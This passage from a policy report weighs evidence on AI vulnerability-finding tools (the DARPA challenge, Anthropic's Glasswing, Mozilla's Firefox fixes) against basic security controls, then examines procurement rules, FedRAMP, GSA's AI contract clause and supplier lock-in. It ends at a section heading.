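DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the best independent test, a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final in August 2025, where their systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. The organizers took real open-source programs, including some that hospitals and critical infrastructure rely on, and set 63 known flaws for the systems to find. They wrote most of the flaws by hand so that a model couldn't remember them from its training data. Systems earned points for an input that triggered a flaw, earned more for a working fix, and lost points for poor accuracy. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

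Together the teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and fixed 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and wrote fixes for 11. A fix took 45 minutes on average. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37% of the planted flaws.

DARPA's most quoted figure is a cost of about $152 per task, but its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a task could be as small as a correct verdict on one bug report. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one team fixed. One good system would cost less, since the seven often found the same flaws. Neither the $152 nor the $8,300 includes the engineers' salaries.

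Older tools deserve some of the credit. Zhang and colleagues tried plain fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until it crashes, and found 34 of the 63 flaws without a language model. They aimed the fuzzer at the parts of each program that they knew were flawed, which gave it an advantage. The AI systems still found at least 20 flaws that fuzzing missed. A buyer should compare an AI product with free tools like this one.

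The quality of fixes also varied a lot between teams with access to the same companies' models. Most teams' fixes were right more than 75% of the time, but two teams' fixes were right only 32% and 23% of the time, and one of those two teams still came third overall. Much of the difference came from engineering and strategy, so an official learns little about how well a product works from hearing that it uses a leading model.

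The models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding software flaws, have since risen from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

### Firefox and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, giving about 50 organizations access to Mythos so that they could find flaws in their own software. One of the most detailed accounts is Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). In a single release of its Firefox browser, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found. It rated 180 of them as serious, meaning that ordinary use, such as visiting a web page, could trigger them. In April it fixed 423 security flaws from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

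Mozilla doesn't sell AI defenses, and outsiders can inspect Firefox's code and the sample of bug reports that Mozilla published. Its experience is therefore strong evidence that AI can help a software maker, but weaker evidence that the software maker needs Mythos. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that an earlier Claude model had found 22 Firefox flaws in two weeks. Between that effort and the one with Mythos, Mozilla built its own system for running the models, removing duplicates and testing each suspected flaw, and it credits both that system and the better model for its results. Mozilla mainly gained speed, as it said it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*.

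More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and others tested the fixes and managed the releases. Few organizations outside the software industry could do the same.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported much larger totals for the whole project, with partners finding more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical in the first month. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. Outsiders can't check most of this. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details, and that almost none of the flaws had been fixed. Anthropic says publishing details too early would help attackers. That is true, but withholding them leaves buyers, like those Akerlof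 described, unable to judge the quality of what they are being sold.

The totals have some outside support. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 serious flaws that notable organizations disclosed in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos.

### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone confirms it, writes a fix and installs it. Anthropic also scans open-source software itself and publishes the running totals on a dashboard. Anthropic (2026) gave these figures for November 2:

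| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms checked it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it was real | 6,009 |
| Anthropic reported it to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a fix | 629 |
| Users installed the fix | unknown |

The number reported includes 3,225 flaws that Anthropic sent straight to maintainers without an outside check.

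A week later Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck published a much lower count of fixes. He found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). By that count maintainers had fixed about 4% of what Anthropic reported, compared with 12% by the dashboard's count. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German trade site KIberblick, compared the two and found that Anthropic's count of 629 fixes includes some that maintainers released without ever answering the report. It also pointed out that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it leaves out any fixes Microsoft or Cisco made in their own products. KIberblick's owners run a small AI scanning service, so they, like VulnCheck, have a stake in the question.

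Even a 12% fix rate is low. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), using numbers copied from the site, lists 97 fixes for 1,596 reports in May, or 6%. The share has since doubled, while the number of unfixed reports has tripled.

People have checked only about one in six of the possible flaws, and 94% of the ones they checked were real. Not every real flaw is dangerous, though. In May, reviewers agreed with the model's "high" or "critical" rating only 62% of the time. The 94% also includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix.

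When Anthropic sends unchecked reports, the maintainers have to check them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data-transfer tool used in a vast number of products, received 45 reports. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that of the 34 he had published, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were minor, and nine still awaited a verdict. Curl is unusually well tested, so other projects may get better reports than Stenberg did.

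**Fixing.** Many open-source maintainers are volunteers. Several told Anthropic in May that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down. By contrast, companies that used Anthropic's commercial scanning tool on their own code fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference mostly to companies' ability to assign staff to their own code. The comparison is rough because the companies' flaws may also have been easier to fix, but Mozilla's experience supports Anthropic's explanation.

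Anthropic notes that a released fix may not be widely installed. Nobody has published installation counts for the fixes to these flaws. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, according to the credit rating agency Moody's. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, Schneier (2026) thought the technology favored defenders as long as they could fix flaws and get the fixes to users quickly. A browser maker can do that because most browsers update themselves. A water utility may have to wait for the controller's manufacturer to release an update and then schedule a shutdown to install it.

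Installing fixes slowly will soon be more dangerous. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says that from January 2027 the company will generally wait 30 days before publishing a serious flaw, down from 90. Anthropic's reason is that other people's models increasingly find the same flaws, so keeping a flaw secret gives less time to fix it. VulnCheck's figures give this some support, as findings marked as duplicates rose from two to 1,670 between September and November. Anthropic accepts that critical infrastructure often can't meet the new deadline and says it will agree on separate timelines with those vendors.

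It is also hard to say how many attacks this work has prevented. VulnCheck has linked 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and knows of attackers using two of them. At the general exploitation rate of 1.4%, attackers would have used about six. Garrity takes the low number as a sign that the flaws weren't very useful to attackers. But defenders may equally have fixed them in time, and many are recent, so attackers may not have used them yet.

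### What ordinary controls achieve

The same money could pay for controls that security teams have recommended for decades. These include multi-factor login (a second proof of identity besides the password), installing security updates promptly, backups, and segmentation, which means dividing a network so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the rest.

Insurers have some of the best data on these controls, because they know both what their customers had in place and who later filed a claim. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared clients' answers to security questionnaires with their cyber claims. Organizations that automatically applied secure settings to their systems (hardening) were about six times less likely to have an incident than those that didn't. Those that patched serious flaws within seven days had about half the risk, though only 24% did so. Multi-factor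 login was associated with a risk 1.4 times lower, and only when the organization used it everywhere that mattered.

Microsoft researchers published a far better result for multi-factor login the same year, estimating that it cut the risk of an account being taken over by more than 99%. Microsoft sells login systems, but the two results don't really conflict, because Microsoft counted accounts and Marsh McLennan counted organizations. An intruder who can't get into 999 protected accounts may still get into the organization through one that somebody forgot to protect, or through an unpatched server.

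Backups help victims recover from break-ins but don't prevent them, so studies that count incidents capture little of their benefit. In a 2024 survey by Sophos, a security vendor, ransomware victims whose backups had also been compromised had median recovery costs of about $3 million, compared with $375,000 for other victims. There is less data on segmentation.

All of these figures are correlations. An organization that hardens its systems probably also has skilled staff and a manager who cares about security, so it would have fewer incidents even if hardening did nothing. Customers may also overstate their security on a form that affects their insurance. In their 2021 review "SoK: Quantifying Cyber Risk", Woods and Böhme show that simple comparisons can also make security spending look harmful, because the organizations that attackers target most also spend the most. Studies that account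 for how exposed and how threatened an organization is do find that better security goes with fewer compromises.

A government could get much better evidence cheaply. If a program can't pay for every utility in its first year, officials could choose by lottery which go first, give some utilities an AI defense and others help with basic security, and compare the results. No trial of this kind appears to have been published.

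Some evidence for the basics doesn't depend on comparing organizations. Mozilla's engineers read the records of what the models had tried and saw many attempts to escape Firefox's sandbox (the sealed area where it runs web pages) by a route that human researchers had used before. The attempts failed because Mozilla had already closed off the whole route with an old-fashioned design change, so nobody needed to find the attacks one by one.

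Anthropic also recommends basic security controls, although it earns nothing from them. In May it wrote that measures such as hardened settings, multi-factor login and thorough logging "improve security without depending on any single patch landing in time".

### Cheaper models

Officials who want an AI product also have to decide how capable a model to pay for. Stanislav Fort's company, AISLE, sells a security system that can run on many models. In April, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave smaller models the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos. All eight found the best-known flaw, in the FreeBSD operating system. One of them cost $0.11 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Anthropic charged $5 per million input tokens for Opus 4.6, and Fort puts Mythos at several times the price of Opus, so Mythos probably costs at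 least a hundred times as much as that smaller model.

The small models did worse on harder tasks. Only one of the eight fully explained a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, a related system. When Fort gave six of them the repaired FreeBSD code, five still reported a flaw in at least one of three attempts. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* also objects that Fort's models got detailed context, such as which code to look at, while Mythos had to search for itself. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the company then built a scanner that goes through a whole codebase, and that small models running in it found the FreeBSD flaw again without hand-picked code.

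AISLE gains if buyers believe the system matters more than the model, just as Anthropic gains if they believe the opposite. DARPA's contest gives AISLE's view some independent support. The second-place system, from the security firm Trail of Bits, deliberately avoided the most expensive reasoning models, and model fees made up only $82,000 of the $359,000 the teams spent.

Checking false alarms can easily cost more than running the model. Suppose a cheap scan costs $10 and produces 100 reports, of which five are real, while an expensive scan costs $1,000 and produces ten reports, including the same five. If an expert needs two hours per report at $100 an hour, the total is $20,010 for the cheap scan and $3,000 for the expensive one. The cheap scan would cost less overall if it came with good automatic checks. Zhang and colleagues found the same imbalance when they used a general-purpose coding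 agent to fix the contest's flaws. The agent produced valid fixes for 33 of the 63 flaws at a cost of $119.53 in model fees, and experts then spent a week checking its work.

A buyer should ask for the total cost of each confirmed and installed fix, including its own staff's time. A vendor that quotes only the price of the model or the number of flaws found has left out most of that cost.

### Who should buy

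The evidence is good enough for a large software maker to buy AI scanning tools now. Such a company owns its code, employs people who can fix it, and can send customers fixes that benefit them all. It should still try several models on code where it already knows some of the flaws, and hire or reassign engineers before it scans everything.

For software that it writes or maintains, a federal agency is in a similar position to Mozilla but has fewer engineers, so scanning makes sense up to the number of flaws its staff can fix. For software that it buys, the vendor has to write the fixes, and the agency gains more from installing them within days than from finding more flaws. The evidence on AI products that detect intruders is too limited to justify a large purchase without a test on the agency's own network.

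A small water utility has the weakest case for AI defenses, because it writes no software and can't repair its suppliers' products. Even the utilities that volunteered for free federal assessments ended up with only half of the recommended practices in place. Most small utilities should follow the advice of McFarlane, a critic of the August letter, and pay for basic security first, including someone to install updates. If OpenAI offers a utility subsidized AI, the useful part may be the training and technical support, provided the utility can use them for this basic work.

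The utility does benefit when others use AI well, because large companies and volunteers maintain the software it runs on. Spending public money on maintainers who can confirm and fix the flaws that models have already found would probably protect more utilities than buying each utility a license. The utilities would still need someone to install the fixes.

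## What happens when procurement rules are relaxed

When Lehane asked the White House for faster FedRAMP approval and quicker contracts, he assumed that procurement rules do the government more harm than good. Economists have tested that assumption on ordinary purchases, from road repairs to IT services, and found conflicting results. Researchers have studied FedRAMP much less, but since 2025 the government has tried something fairly close to what Lehane wanted.

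### Contracts just under the line

Many governments apply their strictest procurement rules only to contracts above a certain value. Suppose a country requires an open auction for contracts worth $100,000 or more and lets officials choose suppliers more freely below that. Contracts worth $98,000 and $102,000 are nearly the same, except that only the larger ones need an auction. If the smaller contracts finish late much more often, the lack of an auction is the likely cause. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

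Officials can distort a comparison of contracts just below and just above the auction threshold by choosing which side a contract falls on. Suppose 100 contracts would naturally fall on each side, and in ten of each hundred the official wants to favor a friend's firm. If those officials trim the ten favored contracts above the threshold until they fit under it, there will be 110 contracts below, 20 of them favored, and 90 above, none favored. Buying without an auction would then look worse than it is for a typical contract. If capable officials had moved their contracts to avoid the paperwork, it would look better than it is. Researchers therefore like cases where the government moved the threshold, because they can compare contracts of the same size before and after.

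The cluster of contracts just below the threshold, known as bunching, is also evidence that the rules burden officials, who would otherwise have no reason to reshape purchases to avoid them. But bunching alone doesn't show whether they are avoiding six months of paperwork or a rival bidder.

### Hungary, the Czech Republic and Italy

Hungary stopped requiring open auctions for contracts that buyers estimated would cost less than a set amount. Buyers make these estimates themselves, and many contracts were then estimated at just below the threshold. Szucs (2024, *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement*) used the reform and an economic model to separate the effect of the looser procedure from the effect of this bunching. Szucs found that officials with more freedom paid higher prices and chose less productive contractors, and that firms with connections gained. Celis Galvez, Titl and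 Schotanus (2025, *Discretion and political favoritism*) also found bunching in Czech construction contracts, around thresholds that the government changed in 2012 and 2016.

The Italian results are mixed. Italy required open auctions for public works above a certain value, while below it officials could more easily choose which firms to invite. Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo compared contracts above and below that value in "The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance" (2018). When officials had more freedom, the same firm was more likely to win repeatedly, but the work was no worse and possibly better. Baltrunaite and colleagues (2021) studied a later reform that gave Italian towns more freedom. More contracts went to politically connected firms, and the winners were less productive. The harm was concentrated in the worse-run agencies.

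Both Italian studies can be right, since a connected firm with low productivity may still finish a road on time. A firm that keeps winning contracts may also be one the town has good reason to trust. Decarolis and colleagues, whom Carril cites, found that discretion in Italian procurement can improve contract performance even when it raises the risk of corruption.

### The American threshold

In the United States, officials can use "simplified acquisition procedures" for purchases below a threshold. These let them work from informal quotes, without the formal scoring plan, negotiation and paperwork that larger contracts need. Congress created the threshold in 1994, as part of reforms that gave officials more freedom. According to a column on VoxEU, critics of those reforms have argued that accountability and performance got worse.

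*Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement* (Carril, 2021) examines the government's decision to raise the threshold from $100,000 to $150,000 in fiscal year 2011. Contracts had bunched just under the old threshold, and after the change they bunched just under the new one.

Carril found little sign that officials were splitting purchases, for example by turning a $120,000 order into one of $100,000 and one of $20,000, which federal rules forbid. The bunching was just as strong among offices that had bought only once from a firm that year. If officials had been splitting purchases, the number of contracts should also have fallen when the threshold rose, because splitting became less necessary, but it went up. Carril estimates that the change led to more than 4,000 extra contracts a year, worth $546 million in all. These were mostly purchases that officials or suppliers hadn't thought worth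 the paperwork.

Contracts under the stricter rules also had more changes after signing, more delays, higher cost overruns and more terminations. Carril estimates that the stricter rules cost the two sides about $12,800 per contract on average, and that officials who wanted a good deal for the government handled more than 82% of purchases. Because most officials behaved well, the rules mainly got in their way. He put the best threshold for the government at $345,000, above the $250,000 that Congress had approved.

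This is good evidence for relaxing the rules on small purchases, but it supports Lehane's requests only partly:

- Contracts between $50,000 and $300,000 made up only 4% of the spending Carril studied. A cost of $12,800 is about 9% of a $150,000 contract but less than 0.1% of a $15 million one, though larger contracts probably cost more to process.
- Carril left out orders under government-wide agreements such as the General Services Administration's schedules, and ChatGPT is available to agencies through one of those.
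- Officials could already use simplified procedures for commercial products worth up to about $7 million. Much AI software probably qualified before Lehane asked for anything.
- Carril measured whether suppliers delivered on time and on budget. A supplier can do both and still leak the agency's data.

He also judged purchases by their value to the agency, which may differ from their value to taxpayers. If an agency buys AI licenses that its staff rarely use, the purchase counts as a gain in his model as long as the agency wanted them.

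### Looser rules and new suppliers

Even formally competitive contracts often attract few bidders. About two-thirds of the contracts Carril studied were officially competitive, but the median contract near the threshold received only one offer. "Winning by Default" (Kang and Miller, 2022) looks for the reason in US contracts for IT and telecommunications. It finds that officials gained little from finding another bidder, because the sellers were fairly similar and officials could already negotiate a good price with the ones they had.

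A contract with one bidder isn't necessarily a scandal, but officials can negotiate well only if they know roughly what the product should cost and do. Few officials know this about frontier models, and AI defenses vary a lot in quality, as DARPA's contest showed.

The US Air Force loosened a different kind of rule. Its competitions for funding research by small companies normally specify the technology it wants, but it also began to run open competitions, where companies could propose anything they thought it would find useful. "Opening up Military Innovation", by Howell, Rathje, Van Reenen and Wong, compared companies that narrowly won an award with companies that narrowly missed one. Winning an open competition led to more commercial innovation and made the military more likely to adopt the technology. Winning a conventional one had neither effect, though it made the company more likely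 to win further awards from the same program. The open competitions also attracted younger firms with less experience of military work.

The Air Force relaxed what it asked for, but companies still had to compete and evaluators still scored their proposals. The results support Lehane's complaint that agencies buy mostly from established suppliers, though his own top-20 model requirement would work against newcomers.

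### When freedom helps

Bosio, Djankov, Glaeser and Shleifer collected data on procurement laws and practice in 187 countries for "Public Procurement in Law and Practice" (2022). Stricter laws were associated with better results only in countries where the public sector had low capacity. They argue that strict rules stop weak or corrupt officials from making bad choices, but also stop capable officials from making good ones. Countries differ in many other ways, so the correlation alone is weak evidence, but it fits the Italian reform, where the harm was concentrated in worse-run agencies, and Carril's finding that American officials mostly behave well.

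Carril estimated how many officials want a good deal, and American officials do well by that measure. But an official who wants a good deal on an AI defense may still be unable to tell whether the product works. An agency that buys laptops well may therefore need stricter rules, or outside testers, when it buys AI. Letting that agency buy a small trial quickly makes sense, since little money is at risk and the trial may teach its staff what they need to know for a larger purchase.

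### Is FedRAMP slow for no benefit?

Lehane argued that FedRAMP takes 12 to 18 months, far longer than a commercial review, without clearly making data safer. He gave no source for the figures.

Slow approvals were a real problem. GAO's *Cloud Security* (January 2024) collected complaints from six agencies and 13 cloud companies. Five of the companies complained of slow or uncertain responses, and one had waited several months for an update on its review. Four had trouble finding an agency sponsor, which most companies needed to apply. Agencies were reluctant to sponsor companies because of the cost.

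But the government wasn't responsible for all of the delay. Four of the six agencies said that companies often weren't ready when they applied. Eight companies said that changing their services to meet the requirements took a lot of time and money, usually because they had built them for commercial customers. Two had to change how they encrypted data. So companies spent part of the wait that Lehane described making security changes that a commercial review might not have required. A separate study would have to test whether those changes made the data safer.

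Nobody knows what the process cost either. Companies estimated $300,000 to $3.7 million and agencies about $12,000 to $706,000, but they counted different things. One company's $367,000 estimate covered only the outside assessor. The White House budget office had never told agencies how to track these costs, so it had no reliable figure for judging whether a reform saved money.

Agencies also often bypassed FedRAMP. In 2019 GAO found that 15 of 24 large agencies didn't always use it, and one agency was using 90 cloud services that FedRAMP hadn't authorized. In early fiscal year 2023, nine agencies still reported using such services. A slow review therefore protects less than it seems to, because staff who need a tool may start using it before the review ends.

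### The Microsoft authorization

The best evidence on whether FedRAMP protects data comes from a 2026 investigation by ProPublica, which obtained internal records on Microsoft's GCC High, a group of cloud services for sensitive government information. The Justice Department adopted GCC High in early 2020 after its own review, and FedRAMP started its review that April.

FedRAMP's reviewers asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where it encrypted data as the data moved between servers. The reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely supplied such detail. Microsoft sent partial answers over several years. Its liaison with FedRAMP told ProPublica that no standard existed for such diagrams, and the company says it provided comprehensive documentation.

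Microsoft hired and paid the outside firms that assessed GCC High, as FedRAMP's rules require. A former reviewer said that two of them, Coalfire and Kratos, privately told FedRAMP that they couldn't get the information they needed for a proper assessment. Kratos says it would never approve a product it couldn't fully vet.

In October 2023, after 480 hours of work and 18 technical meetings, FedRAMP ended its review of Microsoft's GCC High without authorizing it. Microsoft objected, and the Justice Department's chief information officer backed the company. Microsoft hired her in 2025 and says this had nothing to do with the decision. A new team restarted the review in 2024 but got through only two of the many services. It reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway on December 26 and warned agencies of unknown risks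 in an accompanying report. The team explained in its summary that refusing would affect the agencies already using GCC High.

The case partly supports Lehane's claim, because FedRAMP approved GCC High even though it lacked the protection that approval is supposed to show. But FedRAMP's reviewers found the problem twice. They couldn't act on it because agencies were allowed to use GCC High during the review, and by the end of it too many depended on the product.

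Lehane's temporary waiver would create the same situation on purpose. If an agency gives an AI tool to 20,000 employees in January and reviewers find a serious problem in December, the agency would have to take it away from all of them, so reviewers would be under heavy pressure to approve it. An agency could get most of the benefit of early testing with a few hundred users, data that would do little harm if it leaked, and a waiver that ends on a fixed date unless FedRAMP has approved the service.

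Replacing the federal assessment with a commercial audit, as Lehane proposed for the trial period, would not help much either. The company pays for a commercial audit too, so the conflict of interest would remain, and no government reviewers would hear what the auditors had left out.

### FedRAMP 20x and the AI services

In March 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP, announced an overhaul called FedRAMP 20x. Companies show that they meet a set of security indicators, with automated checks where possible and less written description. According to GSA's *AI in Action* (2025), AI cloud companies would also no longer need an agency sponsor, which would remove one of the obstacles companies had described to GAO.

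In August 2025 FedRAMP gave priority to certain AI services. Under the criteria in FedRAMP (2025), a service had to be a conversational AI tool for routine use by federal workers, with demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the council of federal chief information officers. The company had to keep each customer's data separate and be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months. OpenAI was the first company to receive priority, for ChatGPT Enterprise, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT gets one step closer to widespread government use*.

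These criteria don't include Lehane's top-20 requirement. But a small company would struggle to show demand from five agencies before it had permission to sell to them, so the priority still favors well-known companies. It covers chat assistants but not AI defenses, so a company with a tool that detects intruders wouldn't qualify.

FedRAMP authorizes services at different levels, depending on how much harm a breach would do. Low is for data whose loss would do limited harm, and Moderate is for data whose loss would do serious harm. About three-quarters of the authorizations that large agencies were using in April 2023 were Moderate. These are the AI services whose approval dates are public:

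| Service | Level | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini for Government | Low | January 21, 2026 |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise and API (access for other software) | Moderate | Announced April 27, 2026 |
| Perplexity | Class C, similar to Moderate | Reported November 3, 2026 |

The dates come from FedRAMP's *Gemini for Government* listing, OpenAI (2026), and Will (2026). Will's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* describes Perplexity as the first company to go through the full 20x process at the Class C level. OpenAI's authorization came before FedRAMP finalized the 20x rules in June (Bennet, 2026, *New FedRAMP 20x Launched to Provide Better Cloud Certification*).

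OpenAI had planned to finish the Low authorization by early November 2025. At the end of December, GSA still expected the first three AI services to finish in January. OpenAI reached Moderate a little over eight months after the AI priority began. That is faster than 12 to 18 months but much slower than the commercial reviews Lehane described, even though OpenAI had priority and extra help from FedRAMP's staff.

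OpenAI says it didn't have to choose between speed and rigor under 20x. Outsiders can't check that yet, because nobody has published a comparison of how secure services are under the old and new processes. Officials would learn little from a year without breaches, just as a water utility learns little about its AI defense from one. Officials would learn more by paying testers to try to break into a sample of services that went through each process.

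FedRAMP may not have the staff for this. When ProPublica reported on it, budget cuts had left it with about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, the lowest in a decade. GSA told ProPublica that FedRAMP's job is to give agencies enough information to decide, not to determine whether a service is secure enough. Agencies often lack the staff to make that judgment themselves, so they rely on the cloud company and the assessors it pays.

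FedRAMP has become stricter in one respect, since 20x requires companies to look for weaknesses and fix them continuously. Some companies told its director, Pete Waterman, that they didn't have the resources to fix exploitable flaws within days. He said in July 2026 that companies that can't fix dangerous flaws quickly shouldn't be allowed to sell to agencies, according to SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026). Since AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack, the 20x requirement could easily protect more data than the diagrams Microsoft never finished would have, if someone checks that companies follow it.

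### GSA's rule on buying AI

GSA also wrote a standard contract clause for buying AI systems built on large language models. It collected two rounds of comments on drafts, and in June 2026 it proposed the clause as a formal rule. At the end of September it issued a final version as a "class deviation", a departure from its regulations that agencies can use before formal rulemaking is complete. The clause took effect on October 19.

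The GSA's AI contract clause requires suppliers to protect government data and report a material violation within 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The clause overrides a supplier's own terms of service when they conflict. Suppliers must also report within seven days any change that makes the model significantly more biased, less safe or less accurate, according to Will (2026), *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

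Companies objected strongly to the June version. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, described more than 75 comments. Nvidia argued that companies that publish free models couldn't meet duties meant for suppliers that handle government data, so the rule would shut their models out. Palantir, which runs other companies' models on its platform, said it shouldn't be responsible for models it doesn't control. It also asked GSA to withdraw the rule, saying the agency had no authority to issue it.

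Both companies had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Palantir would have carried the legal risk for other companies' mistakes. But a company that publishes a free model and never sees an agency's data can't protect that data, whoever points this out. GSA changed several provisions:

| Subject | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Which subcontractors have duties | Depends on their role | Only those that handle government data |
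| Political content | "Unbiased AI principles" and a ban on embedding partisan judgments | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity |
| Suspending the model | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |

The change on subcontractors closely matches what Nvidia asked for. The change on political content also pleased people with nothing to sell. Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, greeted it with "Hallelujah" (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*), and civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation had objected to the earlier wording. GSA also adopted something like Tillipman's test for which records of AI use count as protected government data. A researcher who compared only the companies' comments with the final text would probably overestimate the companies' influence.

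The companies did not get every change they wanted. GSA gave itself a broader right to suspend a model than it had proposed in June. It exempted fully open models from some rules on foreign control, but not models whose developers publish only the weights. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, says parts of the clause could still keep technology companies out of the government market.

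The clause also lets the government run its own automated tests of a model for bias, truthfulness and safety. Agencies with people who can design the tests could check a supplier's claims without relying on the supplier's results. GSA can also test for "unsolicited ideological content", which it hasn't defined, and this worries civil liberties groups. An official could use that phrase to pressure a company whose model gives politically unwelcome answers.

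## How governments become locked in to a supplier

GSA's contract clause lets the government suspend a supplier's AI model at any time, but that right is of little use to an agency that can't work without the model. An agency's switching cost is the money, time and disruption it would take to change supplier. An agency is locked in when this cost keeps it with a supplier it would otherwise leave. A developer that persuades an agency to buy quickly may therefore win much more than the first contract.

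### From a free year to an expensive renewal

Lock-in often starts with a very low price. An official who can buy a product for a dollar needs almost no budget, and has little reason to hold a competition or ask what the product will cost in two years. Staff then learn which requests the product handles well and which answers they need to check, and they save their projects in it. The IT department connects it to email, case files and databases. The agency's records build up in the supplier's systems, sometimes in formats that other products can't read. When the contract comes up for renewal, the supplier knows that the agency would have to redo most of this work to leave.

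Suppose an agency needs an AI assistant for 10,000 employees for two years. Company B charges $150 per employee per year. Company A charges nothing for the first year and hasn't set a price for the second. The agency takes A's offer. After a year, moving to B would cost $200 per employee in retraining and rebuilt connections, on top of B's $150. Company A can therefore charge almost $350 and keep the customer. At that price, the agency pays nearly $500,000 more over the two years than if it had chosen B, which would have charged $300 per employee.

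If switching cost only $50 per employee, Company A couldn't charge more than about $200 in the second year, and the agency would save $100 per employee compared with B. In this example, the free year costs more in total only if switching costs more than the $150 that the agency saved in the first year. The agency could also agree on the second year's price with A before anyone installs the product. If A committed to $150, the agency would pay $150 per employee in total, however hard the product was to remove.

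A real supplier may charge less than the maximum, because other agencies notice how it treats its existing customers. Even then, its rivals may stop competing. If A renewed at $150, B would have to pay the agency $50 per employee to win it over, so B probably wouldn't bid.

### Mainframes and cloud services

Federal agencies became locked in to suppliers of mainframe computers. Greenstein (1993), in *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages*, studied their purchases and found that an agency was likely to buy its next system from the vendor it already used. Repeat purchases alone are weak evidence of lock-in, because an agency may go back to a vendor it likes. But Greenstein also found that agencies' choices depended on whether a new system was compatible with their existing machines. IBM seemed to do badly with government agencies, and Greenstein traced this largely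 to incompatibilities within IBM's own product line. An agency with old IBM machines had less reason to stay with IBM if it would have to convert its programs even for a new IBM system.

AI developers replace their models every few months, and a careful agency has to retest its prompts each time. That is a good time to test a rival's model too, since the agency is already doing much of the work.

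In the late 1970s, agencies complained that GSA ignored the cost of conversion when it compared bids from computer suppliers. *Switching Costs and Bidding Parity in Government Procurement of Computer Systems* (Cabral and Greenstein, 1989) found the agencies' arguments for counting this cost insufficient, because ignoring it can make the existing supplier compete harder. Suppose a rival bids $9 million and moving to its system would cost another $2 million. If officials count the $2 million, the existing supplier can win with a bid of just under $11 million. If they ignore it, the supplier has to bid less than $9 million. However, an agency that ignores conversion costs will sometimes switch when staying would have been cheaper overall. The method works only if the supplier believes that the agency would leave.

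More recent evidence comes from cloud computing, where customers rent processing power and storage. In July 2025, after a two-year investigation, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that competition in this market was not working well. Its *Summary of final decision* (2025) reports that Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power. Fees for taking data out of a cloud, known as egress fees, and technical differences between services made it harder to leave a cloud or use two at once. The CMA also said that Microsoft's terms for licensing its business software for use in the cloud harmed Amazon and Google.

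The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that few customers switched cloud provider, particularly among smaller businesses. Satisfied customers don't switch either, so the low rate doesn't prove that anyone was trapped by egress fees, which providers charge for moving data out of their cloud. According to *Appendix O Customer views on egress fees*, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority dealt with this partly by asking customers, and it considered giving more weight to those who had switched or thought about it.

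Governments can at least change egress fees. The EU's Data Act will end them from January 2027 for customers who switch cloud provider. The CMA's *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes* records that IBM told the CMA it would charge its EU customers only the cost of the transfer until then, but that this rate wouldn't apply in the UK. The CMA's inquiry group recommended a further investigation under newer powers instead of imposing remedies itself, and the CMA later accepted voluntary commitments, according to Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments*.

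### Microsoft's free year of security

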